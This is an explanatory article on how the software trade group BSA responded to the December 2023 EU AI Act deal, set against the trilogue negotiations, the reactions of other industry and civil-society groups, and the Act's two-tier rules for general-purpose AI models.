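# BSA | The Software Alliance's reaction to the December 2023 EU AI Act deal

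## BSA, the AI Act and the negotiations of 2023

BSA | The Software Alliance is a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. Based in Washington, with an office in Brussels, it lobbies governments on issues including data protection, cybersecurity, copyright and artificial intelligence. Its work in Europe has included the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. Late on 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on the Act's main points, before the full legal text was drafted. BSA welcomed the deal and warned that the technical details were still open.

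### The association and its members

The association started out as the Business Software Alliance, dropped "Business" from its name in 2012 and has since gone back to the older name, which it now uses on its website. In October 2023, two months before the deal, its chief executive listed forty members in a footnote to *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), a statement to a US House subcommittee. They included Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Siemens's industrial software arm, Workday and Zoom. OpenAI, Cohere and Amazon Web Services were not on the list, though all three are on BSA's list from May 2024. BSA therefore had few developers of the largest AI models among its members when it took its positions of 2023.

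BSA's members fund it through dues, which came to about €24.1 million in the financial year to September 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Microsoft was the only member that paid more than a tenth of the total.

BSA is also listed in the EU's Transparency Register (number 75039383277-48), where lobbyists declare their budgets. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, mapped the technology industry's EU lobbying and counted 612 companies and associations, which together spent more than €97 million a year. BSA spent €500,000 of that, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly 100m a year lobbying the EU*, the same as DOT Europe and well behind DigitalEurope's €1.25 million.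 These were the three biggest spenders among the industry's associations. The study appeared only four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the sum is a guide to BSA's general weight in Brussels, not to its spending on the Act. BSA's larger members also lobby for themselves, and Microsoft alone spent €5.25 million, more than ten times BSA's budget.

These companies are interested in the law largely because they sell software to other organisations, which use it on their own staff, patients or clients. Espinel gave Congress a long annex of examples. The pharmacy chain Walgreens forecasts demand for medicines across nearly 9,000 shops on a platform from Databricks, and the credit-reporting company TransUnion uses tools from Splunk to watch for unusual activity on its website. In each case, one company built the system and another decides how to use it. The AI Act calls the first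 a provider and the second a deployer. Espinel argued to Congress that the law should give each one duties that match what it can know. A software company can describe the data behind a lending tool and the tool's known limits, but it generally cannot see how a bank uses the tool after buying it. The bank knows whether a person checks the results and whether customers complain.

Many business software companies are also in the middle of what is usually called the AI value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the organisation that uses the finished product. Microsoft, for example, makes its own AI models, but in 2023 it was also building its Copilot assistants on models from OpenAI. A company in that position is a provider to its customers and a customer of the model's developer, on whom it depends for information about the model. Where the Act would place each duty along the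 chain was a practical question for nearly every BSA member.

### The design of April 2021

The Commission's original proposal took a risk-based approach. It regulated uses of AI according to the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, with the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring and manipulating people with subliminal techniques. Companies could sell high-risk systems that met a set of requirements. A third group, including chatbots and tools that generate or alter images, carried transparency duties so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. The large majority of AI systems had no new obligations.

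Some systems count as high-risk because they are part of products such as medical devices. Others do so because of where organisations use them, and for these the Act has a list, Annex III. In a guide written during the negotiations, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gave its eight areas:

- critical infrastructure
- biometric identification
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
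- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, inform the user, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. These duties apply to a program that ranks job applicants but not to one that sorts invoices, even if both use the same underlying technology.

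The risk-based approach suited companies with broad catalogues, because the duties would apply to a recruitment module, for example, but not to the rest of the product range. In the German register, BSA calls itself "a strong supporter of the risk-based approach of the original AI Act proposal". Espinel recommended similar rules to Congress. They would cover systems that decide on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, but not everyday tools that organise files or fill in forms.

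The boundaries between the proposal's risk categories were unclear. IAPP cited an exercise in which the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence tried to classify more than 100 real systems under the proposal. About 18% came out as high-risk, 42% as low or minimal risk and 1% as banned. The researchers could not classify roughly 40%, and employment was one of the three areas that caused most of the doubt. A supplier of personnel software would face the Act's main set of duties if its product were high-risk, but almost none if it were low or minimal risk.

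Its other weakness became visible only later. Classifying systems by use doesn't suit the models behind products like ChatGPT, which have no single use. The proposal predated the first public generative AI tools and had no specific requirements for them. To fill the gap, the member states wanted the Commission to write tailored rules a year and a half after the Act came into force. Parliament instead put duties directly on the developers of what the negotiators then called foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

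### Five trilogues

An EU regulation like the AI Act needs the approval of both the European Parliament, which is elected by voters, and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. Each first settles its own position on the Commission's proposal. Representatives of the two then work out a common version in private meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends.

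The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) shows how the negotiations worked. It is a note to the member states' ambassadors from Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments. An attached table goes through the Act line by line, with columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and a draft joint text. Lines marked green are ready for confirmation, and those marked red need a political decision. Officials settle what they can in technical meetings and leave the rest to the politicians.

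Parliament's and the Council's negotiators can each agree only to what their mandate allows. When the Spanish presidency wanted to go beyond the Council's position, it had to ask the ambassadors for a revised mandate, which it did in July, September and October 2023, and again before the last round. Parliament wanted organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they used a high-risk system, and the Council's position had no such duty. Spain told the ambassadors that there would be no overall agreement without some form of this duty, and asked whether they would accept a light version.

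The timetable ran as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position unanimously. |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament confirms its position in a plenary vote. The first trilogue opens immediately afterwards, and each institution sets out its priorities. |
| 18 July 2023 | Negotiators agree some of the less controversial parts and most of the measures to support innovation. |
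| 2–3 October 2023 | They endorse more of the easier provisions, but fail to agree on the Act's scope, the list of high-risk uses or the method for classifying a system as high-risk. |
| 24 October 2023 | They agree on the classification method. Foundation models, governance, bans and policing stay open. |
| 6–8 December 2023 | The fifth and final trilogue ends in a political agreement. |

Spain's note listed twelve topics for that last session, including foundation models, the bans, fines, access to source code, exceptions for police and national security, and the date the Act would take effect. Talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours, until 1 p.m. on Thursday. Agence Europe reported that by then the negotiators had dealt with foundation models and general-purpose AI. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but the news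 agency judged that Parliament's approach had largely won. The negotiators resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday and finished shortly before midnight. In that second sitting they dealt with the bans and national security, and the governments seemed to have the advantage on those issues.

### The deal, and the text that did not yet exist

The deal kept the Act's risk-based structure. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, most AI systems would remain free of obligations, high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and oversight, and a short list of practices would be banned. That list had grown and, according to the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, included emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build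 recognition databases. Parliament also obtained the assessment of fundamental rights it had sought, which would apply to banks and insurers too. General-purpose models would have their own two tiers of rules, the stricter for models that could pose systemic risks, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce them. Fines would reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for breaking the bans, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. The bans would apply six months after the Act came into force, the rules on general-purpose models after twelve months and most of the remainder after two years.

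All this came from press releases, because there was no finished text. EU negotiators usually agree on specific wording. This time, they dealt with the last outstanding topics "at a 'principles' level" and left the drafting to officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Time pressure was part of the reason, as many feared that the Act would be delayed by another year without a deal before Parliament closed.

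By late November the two sides had provisionally agreed on dozens of articles, including most of those on the duties of companies that make high-risk systems, although some still needed a final check. The contested parts were still unwritten, and their wording would determine which companies had to do what. For example, it seemed that a business selling another firm's AI system under its own brand would take over the provider's obligations. Morrison Foerster could not say whether the original provider would keep any of them, or how much help the developer of a general-purpose model would owe to companies building on it.

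Even well-informed observers described the deal differently. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced on the night of the deal, in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), that the negotiators had agreed on clear definitions that gave model developers legal certainty. Soon afterwards, Morrison Foerster's lawyers wrote that they were unsure whether the two sides had settled on one term for such models. They also thought a general exemption for open-source models was unlikely, since neither institution's press release mentioned one. Agence Europe, however, reported that open-source models would be exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or formed part of a high-risk system.

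After the December deal, officials still had to turn its principles into articles in further technical meetings. The text then needed a legal and linguistic revision, as eucrim's *AI Act* noted, and formal adoption by Parliament and the Council. The drafting took about eight weeks. On 2 February 2024 the Council added the final compromise text to its December press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Parliament endorsed the deal on 13 March, the date of Renew Europe's *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024). In December, BSA was therefore reacting to a set of principles whose legal wording its members had not seen.

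## What BSA said about the deal

BSA responded with a five-sentence statement by Matteo Quattrocchi, its Brussels-based policy director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. BSA (2023) published it with a brief introduction under the headline *BSA Welcomes AI Act Agreement, Urges Balanced Implementation*.

### The statement

Quattrocchi began by congratulating the EU institutions on reaching a political agreement, but gave no opinion on its terms.

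He then said that the uptake of AI in Europe would be "instrumental to growth and innovation". BSA's members make money when organisations adopt AI. If the law made a bank or a hospital nervous about using AI software, the supplier could lose a sale even where the legal duty fell on the customer. In the same sentence he called for a "balanced" legal framework that would promote responsible technology and protect citizens' rights. He did not say whether the deal had achieved this. BSA's headline called for balanced implementation, which suggests that achieving it still depended on the work ahead.

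Quattrocchi then warned that the Act needed more work on the "many technical aspects" that would put the political agreement into effect, and that those details "will be fundamental for how AI is developed and deployed in the EU". This was the strongest claim in the statement, and it was reasonable because officials had not yet turned the deal's principles into articles. But Quattrocchi did not single out any detail that BSA wanted changed or protected.

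He ended with an offer to keep working with the institutions on "implementing a risk-based approach to responsible AI". BSA's introduction also described the technical work as a way to achieve the Act's risk-based approach. BSA therefore wrote as if that approach had survived the negotiations, though several other industry associations denied that it had.

Saturday 9 December is the better date for BSA's statement, although BSA's page is dated Friday 8 December. The introduction gives Saturday as the day of issue, and Quattrocchi spoke of the agreement "announced Friday", as someone would the next day. BSA does not explain the difference. The negotiators finished at about six in the evening in Washington, where BSA has its headquarters, so a statement sent out in Brussels in the first hours of Saturday would still have gone out on Friday by Washington time. Or BSA may have dated the page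 by the day of the deal.

Quattrocchi did not mention general-purpose AI models, foundation models or the two tiers of rules for them. He also did not mention copyright, the bans, the fines or any article of the Act. The omission of models is the most noticeable, because BSA and five other associations had objected to the proposed rules for them in a joint statement on 27 November, eleven days before the deal. For its priorities, BSA referred readers to a position paper, which it had published on 20 September, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023).

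### What the press took from it

The statement came across differently depending on which sentences people quoted. Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), a collection of ten reactions, included two of Quattrocchi's sentences in reverse order, with the warning about technical details before the sentence on uptake and balance. Reuters left out the congratulations, so BSA sounded cautious to its readers.

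Politico Pro, a subscription news service for policy professionals, covered the Act on 11 December in an article by Gian Volpicelli. In a notice about the article on its website, BSA reproduced only the sentence on uptake and balance, and wrote that Quattrocchi "praises the EU AI Act for its risk-based approach". This summary is more positive than the December statement, in which Quattrocchi looked forward to implementing such an approach but did not praise the Act for having one. The quoted sentence does not mention risk. Quattrocchi may have said more to Politico, or BSA may have made his message more positive when condensing it. The notice also omits the warning about details.

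BSA was also absent from some of the coverage of industry's complaints, and Quattrocchi had offered journalists little criticism to quote. In a Fortune newsletter, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Meyer (2023) described both technology lobbyists and rights activists as dissatisfied and quoted two groups on each side. Axios' *Industry groups wary of landmark EU AI Act* (2023) quoted two other associations.

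### How others reacted

Other groups also had to react without a legal text, and several were much blunter. CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, published *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) on 9 December. The association's members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. DigitalEurope, the biggest spender among the industry's associations in Brussels, responded with *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023). AmCham EU, the chamber of commerce for American companies with business in Europe, followed a few days later with *Balancing the AI Act* (2023).

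Two civil society groups published their reactions on 9 December. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published *EU AI Act* (2023), and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) published *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023).

| Group | Did it welcome the deal? | What it objected to by name |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | Yes | Nothing |
| AmCham EU | Yes, as a "critical milestone" | Nothing |
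| DigitalEurope | Partly. It called the agreement a milestone but questioned the cost. | The late addition of rules for foundation models; the cost of compliance, especially for small software companies |
| CCIA Europe | No, though it liked some of the changes | Duties on developers of the technologies beneath many other systems; strict rules or bans for some low-risk systems; the haste of the talks |
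| BEUC | Partly. It welcomed the ban on social scoring and consumers' right to sue as a group. | The lack of independent audits for models like those behind ChatGPT; the continued use of emotion recognition on consumers; light rules for AI toys and virtual assistants |
| EDRi | No, though it saw limited gains for human rights | Exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition; the narrow bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition; exemptions for police, migration and security authorities; developers' freedom to decide that a system is not high-risk |

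AmCham EU's reaction was the closest to BSA's. It too said that important issues remained for the technical meetings, asked for a balance between innovation and safeguards, and offered to help. The European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, was warmer than either. In MLex's *European Tech Alliance voices support for EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023), the alliance's secretary general expressed appreciation for the effort to regulate high-risk uses without overly burdensome rules.

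BSA's warning about details was not unusual either. CCIA Europe complained that important details were missing, and DigitalEurope called the coming technical work "key". BusinessEurope (2023), the employers' federation, considered the deal a positive but rushed step, and feared that legal uncertainty would hold back investment. Both BusinessEurope and EDRi said the devil was in the detail, though they agreed on almost nothing else.

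The industry groups disagreed more clearly on whether the deal was still risk-based. CCIA Europe said the deal largely departed from the approach in the Commission's proposal. DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said her organisation had supported rules based on the uses of AI, and that the attempt to regulate foundation models had turned this "on its head". In their view, duties on a model's developer apply to the technology itself, however a customer later uses it. DigitalEurope also worried about the total burden on small companies, citing a study for the Commission's own impact assessment that put the cost of compliance at around €300,000 for a firm of 50 people.

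At least four of the five associations that had signed the November statement alongside BSA criticised the deal within days, including CCIA Europe. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, was "disappointed by the significant departure" from the original framework and said that the deal's success would depend on the technical details. (Its page is dated 7 December, a day before the deal.) eco (2023), the German internet industry association, called the Act a missed opportunity and regretted that Germany, France and Italy had failed to get codes of conduct for foundation models. The Information Technology Industry Council said in a release quoted by Axios that it remained concerned about the "two-tier approach to foundation models", which it expected to cause significant legal uncertainty. BSA had shared their objections in November but did not repeat them in December.

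Industry and civil society groups often disagreed about the same provisions. CCIA Europe welcomed a provision letting developers show that a system on the high-risk list did not pose a high risk. EDRi called this a loophole. In *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, the digital rights group Access Now also called it a loophole and blamed lobbying by industry and governments. DigitalEurope thought the rules on general-purpose models were a mistake, while BEUC thought they were too weak. BSA took no public side on either question when the deal was announced.

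### Why BSA was so mild

The documents best support the simplest explanation, that BSA approved of the Act's core. It had backed the risk-based approach for years. On 2 February 2024, when the member states' deputy ambassadors approved the final wording, BSA's *AI Act Helps Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credited the Act with reflecting several of the association's priorities: the risk-based approach, duties that matched a company's role in the AI value chain, and a definition of AI in line with the work of international partners. This specific praise, two months after the deal, suggests that BSA was not merely being polite in December.

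This approval did not necessarily extend to everything in the deal. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, BSA endorsed the "original" proposal, which predated the rules on general-purpose models (*EU AI Act*, 2024, dated 29 June 2024). BSA could support the Act's main structure while disliking the negotiators' additions. In *Ambition Is the Word* (2024), a BSA blog post of 14 February, Quattrocchi used the heading "A Risk-Based Approach – for Almost All AI" and identified the rules on general-purpose models as the exception.

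The documents also support the explanation that BSA was cautious because no text existed yet, but this explains less. Quattrocchi's emphasis on unfinished work fits it. However, BSA's fellow associations had no text either, and they objected to the rules on foundation models, whose main features the institutions had announced. BSA's statement of 2 February did not mention those rules, even though the wording was available by then. The difference in tone also persisted. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation*, from February 2024, CCIA Europe complained that many rules remained unclear and could slow down innovation, while BSA spoke only of more work ahead. The missing text may explain why BSA was vague about details in December, but it cannot explain its continued silence on foundation models.

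BSA may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the people drafting the law. It certainly wanted to remain involved. In *Closer and Stronger* (2024), published after Parliament's vote in March 2024, BSA stressed continued engagement and promised to work with the institutions on secondary legislation and guidelines. These would settle much of what the Act meant in practice, so BSA had good reason to want a hearing. But none of its public documents shows that it held back criticism to get one, so that remains conjecture.

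The same is true of the idea that BSA was following its largest members. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the EU in an interview that Axios published on 11 December, saying it had spent "a lot of time listening and learning". Microsoft is BSA's biggest source of dues in recent accounts. But Meyer also lists Microsoft among the funders of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose vice president said that the EU should have "hit pause" on legislating. Microsoft's funding evidently did not commit an organisation to Smith's view.

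Some evidence counts against the idea that BSA stayed quiet to protect its access. Offers to cooperate are routine in such statements, and CCIA Europe made one in the same press release in which it called the deal half-baked. BSA had also criticised another EU law that year, the Data Act, which covers data sharing and switching between cloud services. As negotiations on it opened in March 2023, BSA warned that several provisions, which it named, risked stifling innovation and competition. It was evidently willing to criticise lawmakers it still had to deal with. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by December 2023 the politicians had already settled the main points of the AI Act, so a public complaint had less chance of changing them.

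## General-purpose AI models: BSA's objections and the two-tier rules

BSA said nothing about general-purpose models in December 2023, after more than a year of objections. In September 2022 it wanted lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. By November 2023 it mainly objected to how lawmakers would identify the most powerful models, and it wanted developers to share information with the companies that use their models.

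### From exclusion to conditions

The dispute began before ChatGPT came out. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies building on them, but gave them no other duties. Kutterer (2024) wrote in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, made the first attempt to go further. It proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that could end up in high-risk uses.

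BSA (2022) responded on 27 September by leading a joint statement in which ten industry associations urged the EU institutions to reject the idea. They called it a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective, asked lawmakers to keep to the risk-based approach, and warned that the change could stifle innovation. They also expected it to harm open-source development, in which programmers publish their code for anyone to use and change. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) includes their argument that open-source developers would have to comply at every phase of development, whether or not they put anything on the market. They argued that responsibility would extend to everyone who had worked on code that might eventually become part of a general-purpose tool.

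On 18 November 2022 the member states agreed on the position they would formally adopt in December. In BSA's *EU AI Act Should Maintain High-Risk Approach to Advance Digital Transformation* (2022), Quattrocchi asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI, but found it "more problematic" that the Act would cover general-purpose AI at all. He objected to high-risk duties for systems "that can be used for many different low-risk purposes". A supplier selling a language model only for summarising meetings, for example, might have to meet the requirements for recruitment because the model can also rank job applicants. The Council's text was less severe. As Kutterer noted, it let a developer avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

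ChatGPT appeared at the end of that month. Parliament's lead negotiators then considered treating text generators like it as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Parliament settled instead on separate duties for foundation models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they used in training.

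In its response of 11 May 2023, BSA (2023) no longer asked lawmakers to exclude general-purpose models. It objected that the rules did not reflect companies' different roles and business models, and that they probably would not address some concerns about specific applications. In other words, rules for a model could burden its developer without preventing harm, because the harm depends on how the model is used. In September, BSA also signed a letter asking negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

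In October the negotiators began to consider a top tier for "very capable" foundation models, possibly with independent audits. France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring what researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models called "mandatory self-regulation". France hoped that its start-up Mistral AI would become a European rival to OpenAI. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

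Six associations issued BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) on 27 November, at this point in the talks. They wrote that the Act should regulate uses according to risk, "not the types of technology being used". They objected to labelling models "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to the risk of a finished AI system. They wanted any technical measure to reflect scientific consensus and follow consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They also wanted a "co-regulatory process", in which companies along the value chain would help to shape the rules. This was close to what the three governments wanted, though vaguer.

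The associations asked for one new duty, a formal mechanism in the Act for sharing information about what a model can and cannot do, to help companies comply. They opposed new copyright duties, arguing that the EU's Copyright Directive already allowed text and data mining and let rightsholders opt out, and that nobody had assessed the impact of further duties.

### How the two tiers work

The final Act sets out the two tiers in Articles 51 to 56. The four main duties for all models are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A developer must:

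- keep technical documentation, including details of training, testing and evaluation, for the authorities
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

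Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their models pose a systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to a chart in the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), they must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 56, the AI Office oversees codes of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

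The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) estimated in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models were above the threshold. By February 2025, several flagship models had exceeded it, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

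A standard estimate shows what the threshold means in practice. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word in the training data):

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10^25 for one with 400 billion, which is above it. With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

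BSA objects because this calculation leaves out how the model is used. The larger model's developer would face the stricter duties even if customers used it only to summarise meetings. If a bank used the smaller model to score loan applicants, the model's developer would stay in the lower tier, although the provider of the scoring system would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Exceeding the compute threshold, however, only creates a presumption that a model presents systemic risks. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model does not present them. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the stricter tier. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft of 7 December,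 also listed the model's reach, which the draft presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access. This criterion takes account of a model's place in the economy, but not of what its users do with it.

### What became of the November demands

| What the associations wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| A classification tied to the risk of the finished AI system | Rejected. Capabilities and compute come first, though a developer can contest the result. |
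| A technical measure based on scientific consensus and consultation | Partly met. The Act fixes an initial figure, but the Commission can change it with advice from outside experts. |
| A co-regulatory process | Partly met. Industry can help to write codes of practice, but the duties behind them are binding. |
| A mechanism for sharing information about models | Largely met. Companies that build AI systems on a model get the information. Organisations that only use the finished product have no such right under Article 53. |
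| No new copyright duties | Rejected. Developers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content. |

Under recital 111 of the Act, the AI Office is to consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold. The associations had wanted that consultation before lawmakers chose a number. They lost less on copyright than it appears, because the required policy relies on the same opt-out they had cited. The public summary was the more substantial addition.

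Stanford CRFM's researchers found support for transparency in Parliament's position, in Spain's proposal and even in the proposal from France, Germany and Italy, so the associations do not deserve credit for the duty to share information.

In his February 2024 blog post for BSA, Quattrocchi wrote that the Act now had rules for general-purpose models "regardless of the risk they may pose". This is true only of the lower tier, since the stricter tier applies to models that pose systemic risks, as he wrote a few paragraphs later. It would have been more accurate to say that both tiers disregard the risk of a particular use. He approved of one part of the rules, calling cooperation between developers and their customers "particularly crucial" in high-risk settings, where the organisation deploying the model is responsible for complying with the Act.

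### Should the law regulate the model or its use?

Hacker, a law professor, argued that leaving models out of the Act would shift the burden to the companies building on them, and that correcting an error in a thousand products costs more than correcting it once in the model. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. Stanford CRFM's researchers added that model developers often have more bargaining power than their customers, who therefore cannot rely on contracts to get the information they need. The researchers judged most of their proposed disclosures to be cheap, though they left out the cost of legal staff and acknowledged that their estimates could be wrong.

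These arguments are awkward for BSA because many of its members are customers of model developers. The associations' own request for information amounted to a duty on the developer. They had tied the request to compliance in high-risk uses, but a developer can rarely know in advance which customers will have such uses, so it is simpler to prepare the documentation for everyone.

Kutterer also rejected the claim that the deal had abandoned the risk-based approach. She argued that systemic risk is by nature not confined to one use, so adding it widened the approach. She also argued that the rules would burden a few developers while helping everyone who built on their models.

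BSA's criticism of the threshold has more support. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful over time, because smaller models with more and better training data were already outperforming larger ones. She also thought it unclear how a model's capabilities related to particular systemic risks. Stanford's researchers wanted to define the upper tier by a model's demonstrated effect on society, which regulators might measure by its number of customers or the number of high-risk systems built on it. Hacker accepted the compute test but wanted the threshold lowered to 10^24 to include models such as GPT-3.5. None of them concluded that the Act should exclude general-purpose models. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission defended the Act's threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models, which a "handful of companies" were developing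 at the time.

The final Act partly addressed BSA's earlier concerns about low-risk uses and open source. Developers do not take on all the high-risk duties merely because someone could use their model for recruitment, which is what Quattrocchi feared in 2022. Most open-source developers are also exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright duties. Hacker thought even this exemption was too generous. Users can easily remove the safety features of a model they have downloaded, so he recommended prohibiting open release for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. His objection is about what happens after a capable model is released, so BSA's concern for people who contribute code to shared projects does not answer it.

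### The charge that this served large developers

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory saw self-interest in the industry's position. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which it published in February 2023, argued that general-purpose AI came mainly from American giants such as Google and Microsoft, whose lobbying had led Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of regulating it. *Byte by byte*, published that November, argued that rules confined to applications would leave model developers largely unregulated and their customers with all the work.

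The group had obtained minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". BSA, whose biggest funder is Microsoft, was making the same argument. But neither publication mentions BSA, and BSA and Microsoft did not always agree. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft said in a paper of 13 October that it wanted the Act to cover only "the most capable category" of foundation models. Six weeks later, BSA objected to the criteria for such a category.

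A better reason to doubt that BSA spoke for all companies building on models is that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford's researchers. These firms had much the same place in the value chain as many BSA members, but the alliance didn't include the large developers that BSA did. The Observatory was probably right that large developers stood to gain from BSA's position. It is less clear whether BSA took that position for their sake, and its request for information would have given them more work.

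### The guidelines, the Code and the Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That spring, the Commission had consulted on guidelines that again used training compute to determine which models and companies the duties would cover. In its response of 21 May, BSA (2025) called this compute measure an "arbitrary threshold" and asked for a test of whether a model's core capabilities could pose a significant risk. Hadrien Valembois, by then BSA's policy director for the region, said that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails, for example, should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model with broad public uses.

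BSA criticised the threshold for being rigid and for needing constant revision. A capability test would be less rigid, but companies would find the result harder to predict. AFME, a trade association for Europe's financial markets, shared BSA's concern about narrow adaptations but differed on the measure, agreeing in its response, *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*, that compute was currently the best one available.

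In July, the Commission kept the compute test despite BSA's objections but gave BSA most of what it wanted for companies that modify someone else's model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 operations, it can generate language, images or video, and it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The draft would have treated companies that modify a model as providers if the modification used at least 3 × 10^21 operations. The final version generally does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge reported that few current modifications would reach that threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 700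 times the figure in the draft, and Valembois's email filter would fall well below it.

BSA was also fairly satisfied with the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the model rules. In March 2025 it had objected to parts of a draft that went beyond the Act. A month later, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory was accusing large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. When the final version appeared in July, BSA (2025) welcomed its greater flexibility, better protection of trade secrets and reference to the Copyright Directive's exception for data mining. Valembois still found some provisions "concerning", but did not identify them, and asked for more time before the Code became "binding". Developers can in fact choose not to sign it, but they must then show the Commission that they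 comply in another way.

BSA next disputed a draft regulation on how the Commission would evaluate general-purpose models. In comments on 9 April 2026, BSA (2026) objected to giving evaluators source code, the same access as a developer's employees, and model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights can copy or retrain the model, and BSA argued that controlled access through an interface would be enough. It also pointed out that an open-source model may run on thousands of systems that its developer does not control. The argument about weights mainly protected members that develop large models, such as OpenAI and Cohere. The Observatory's charge fits this submission better than it fits BSA's statements of 2022 and 2023.

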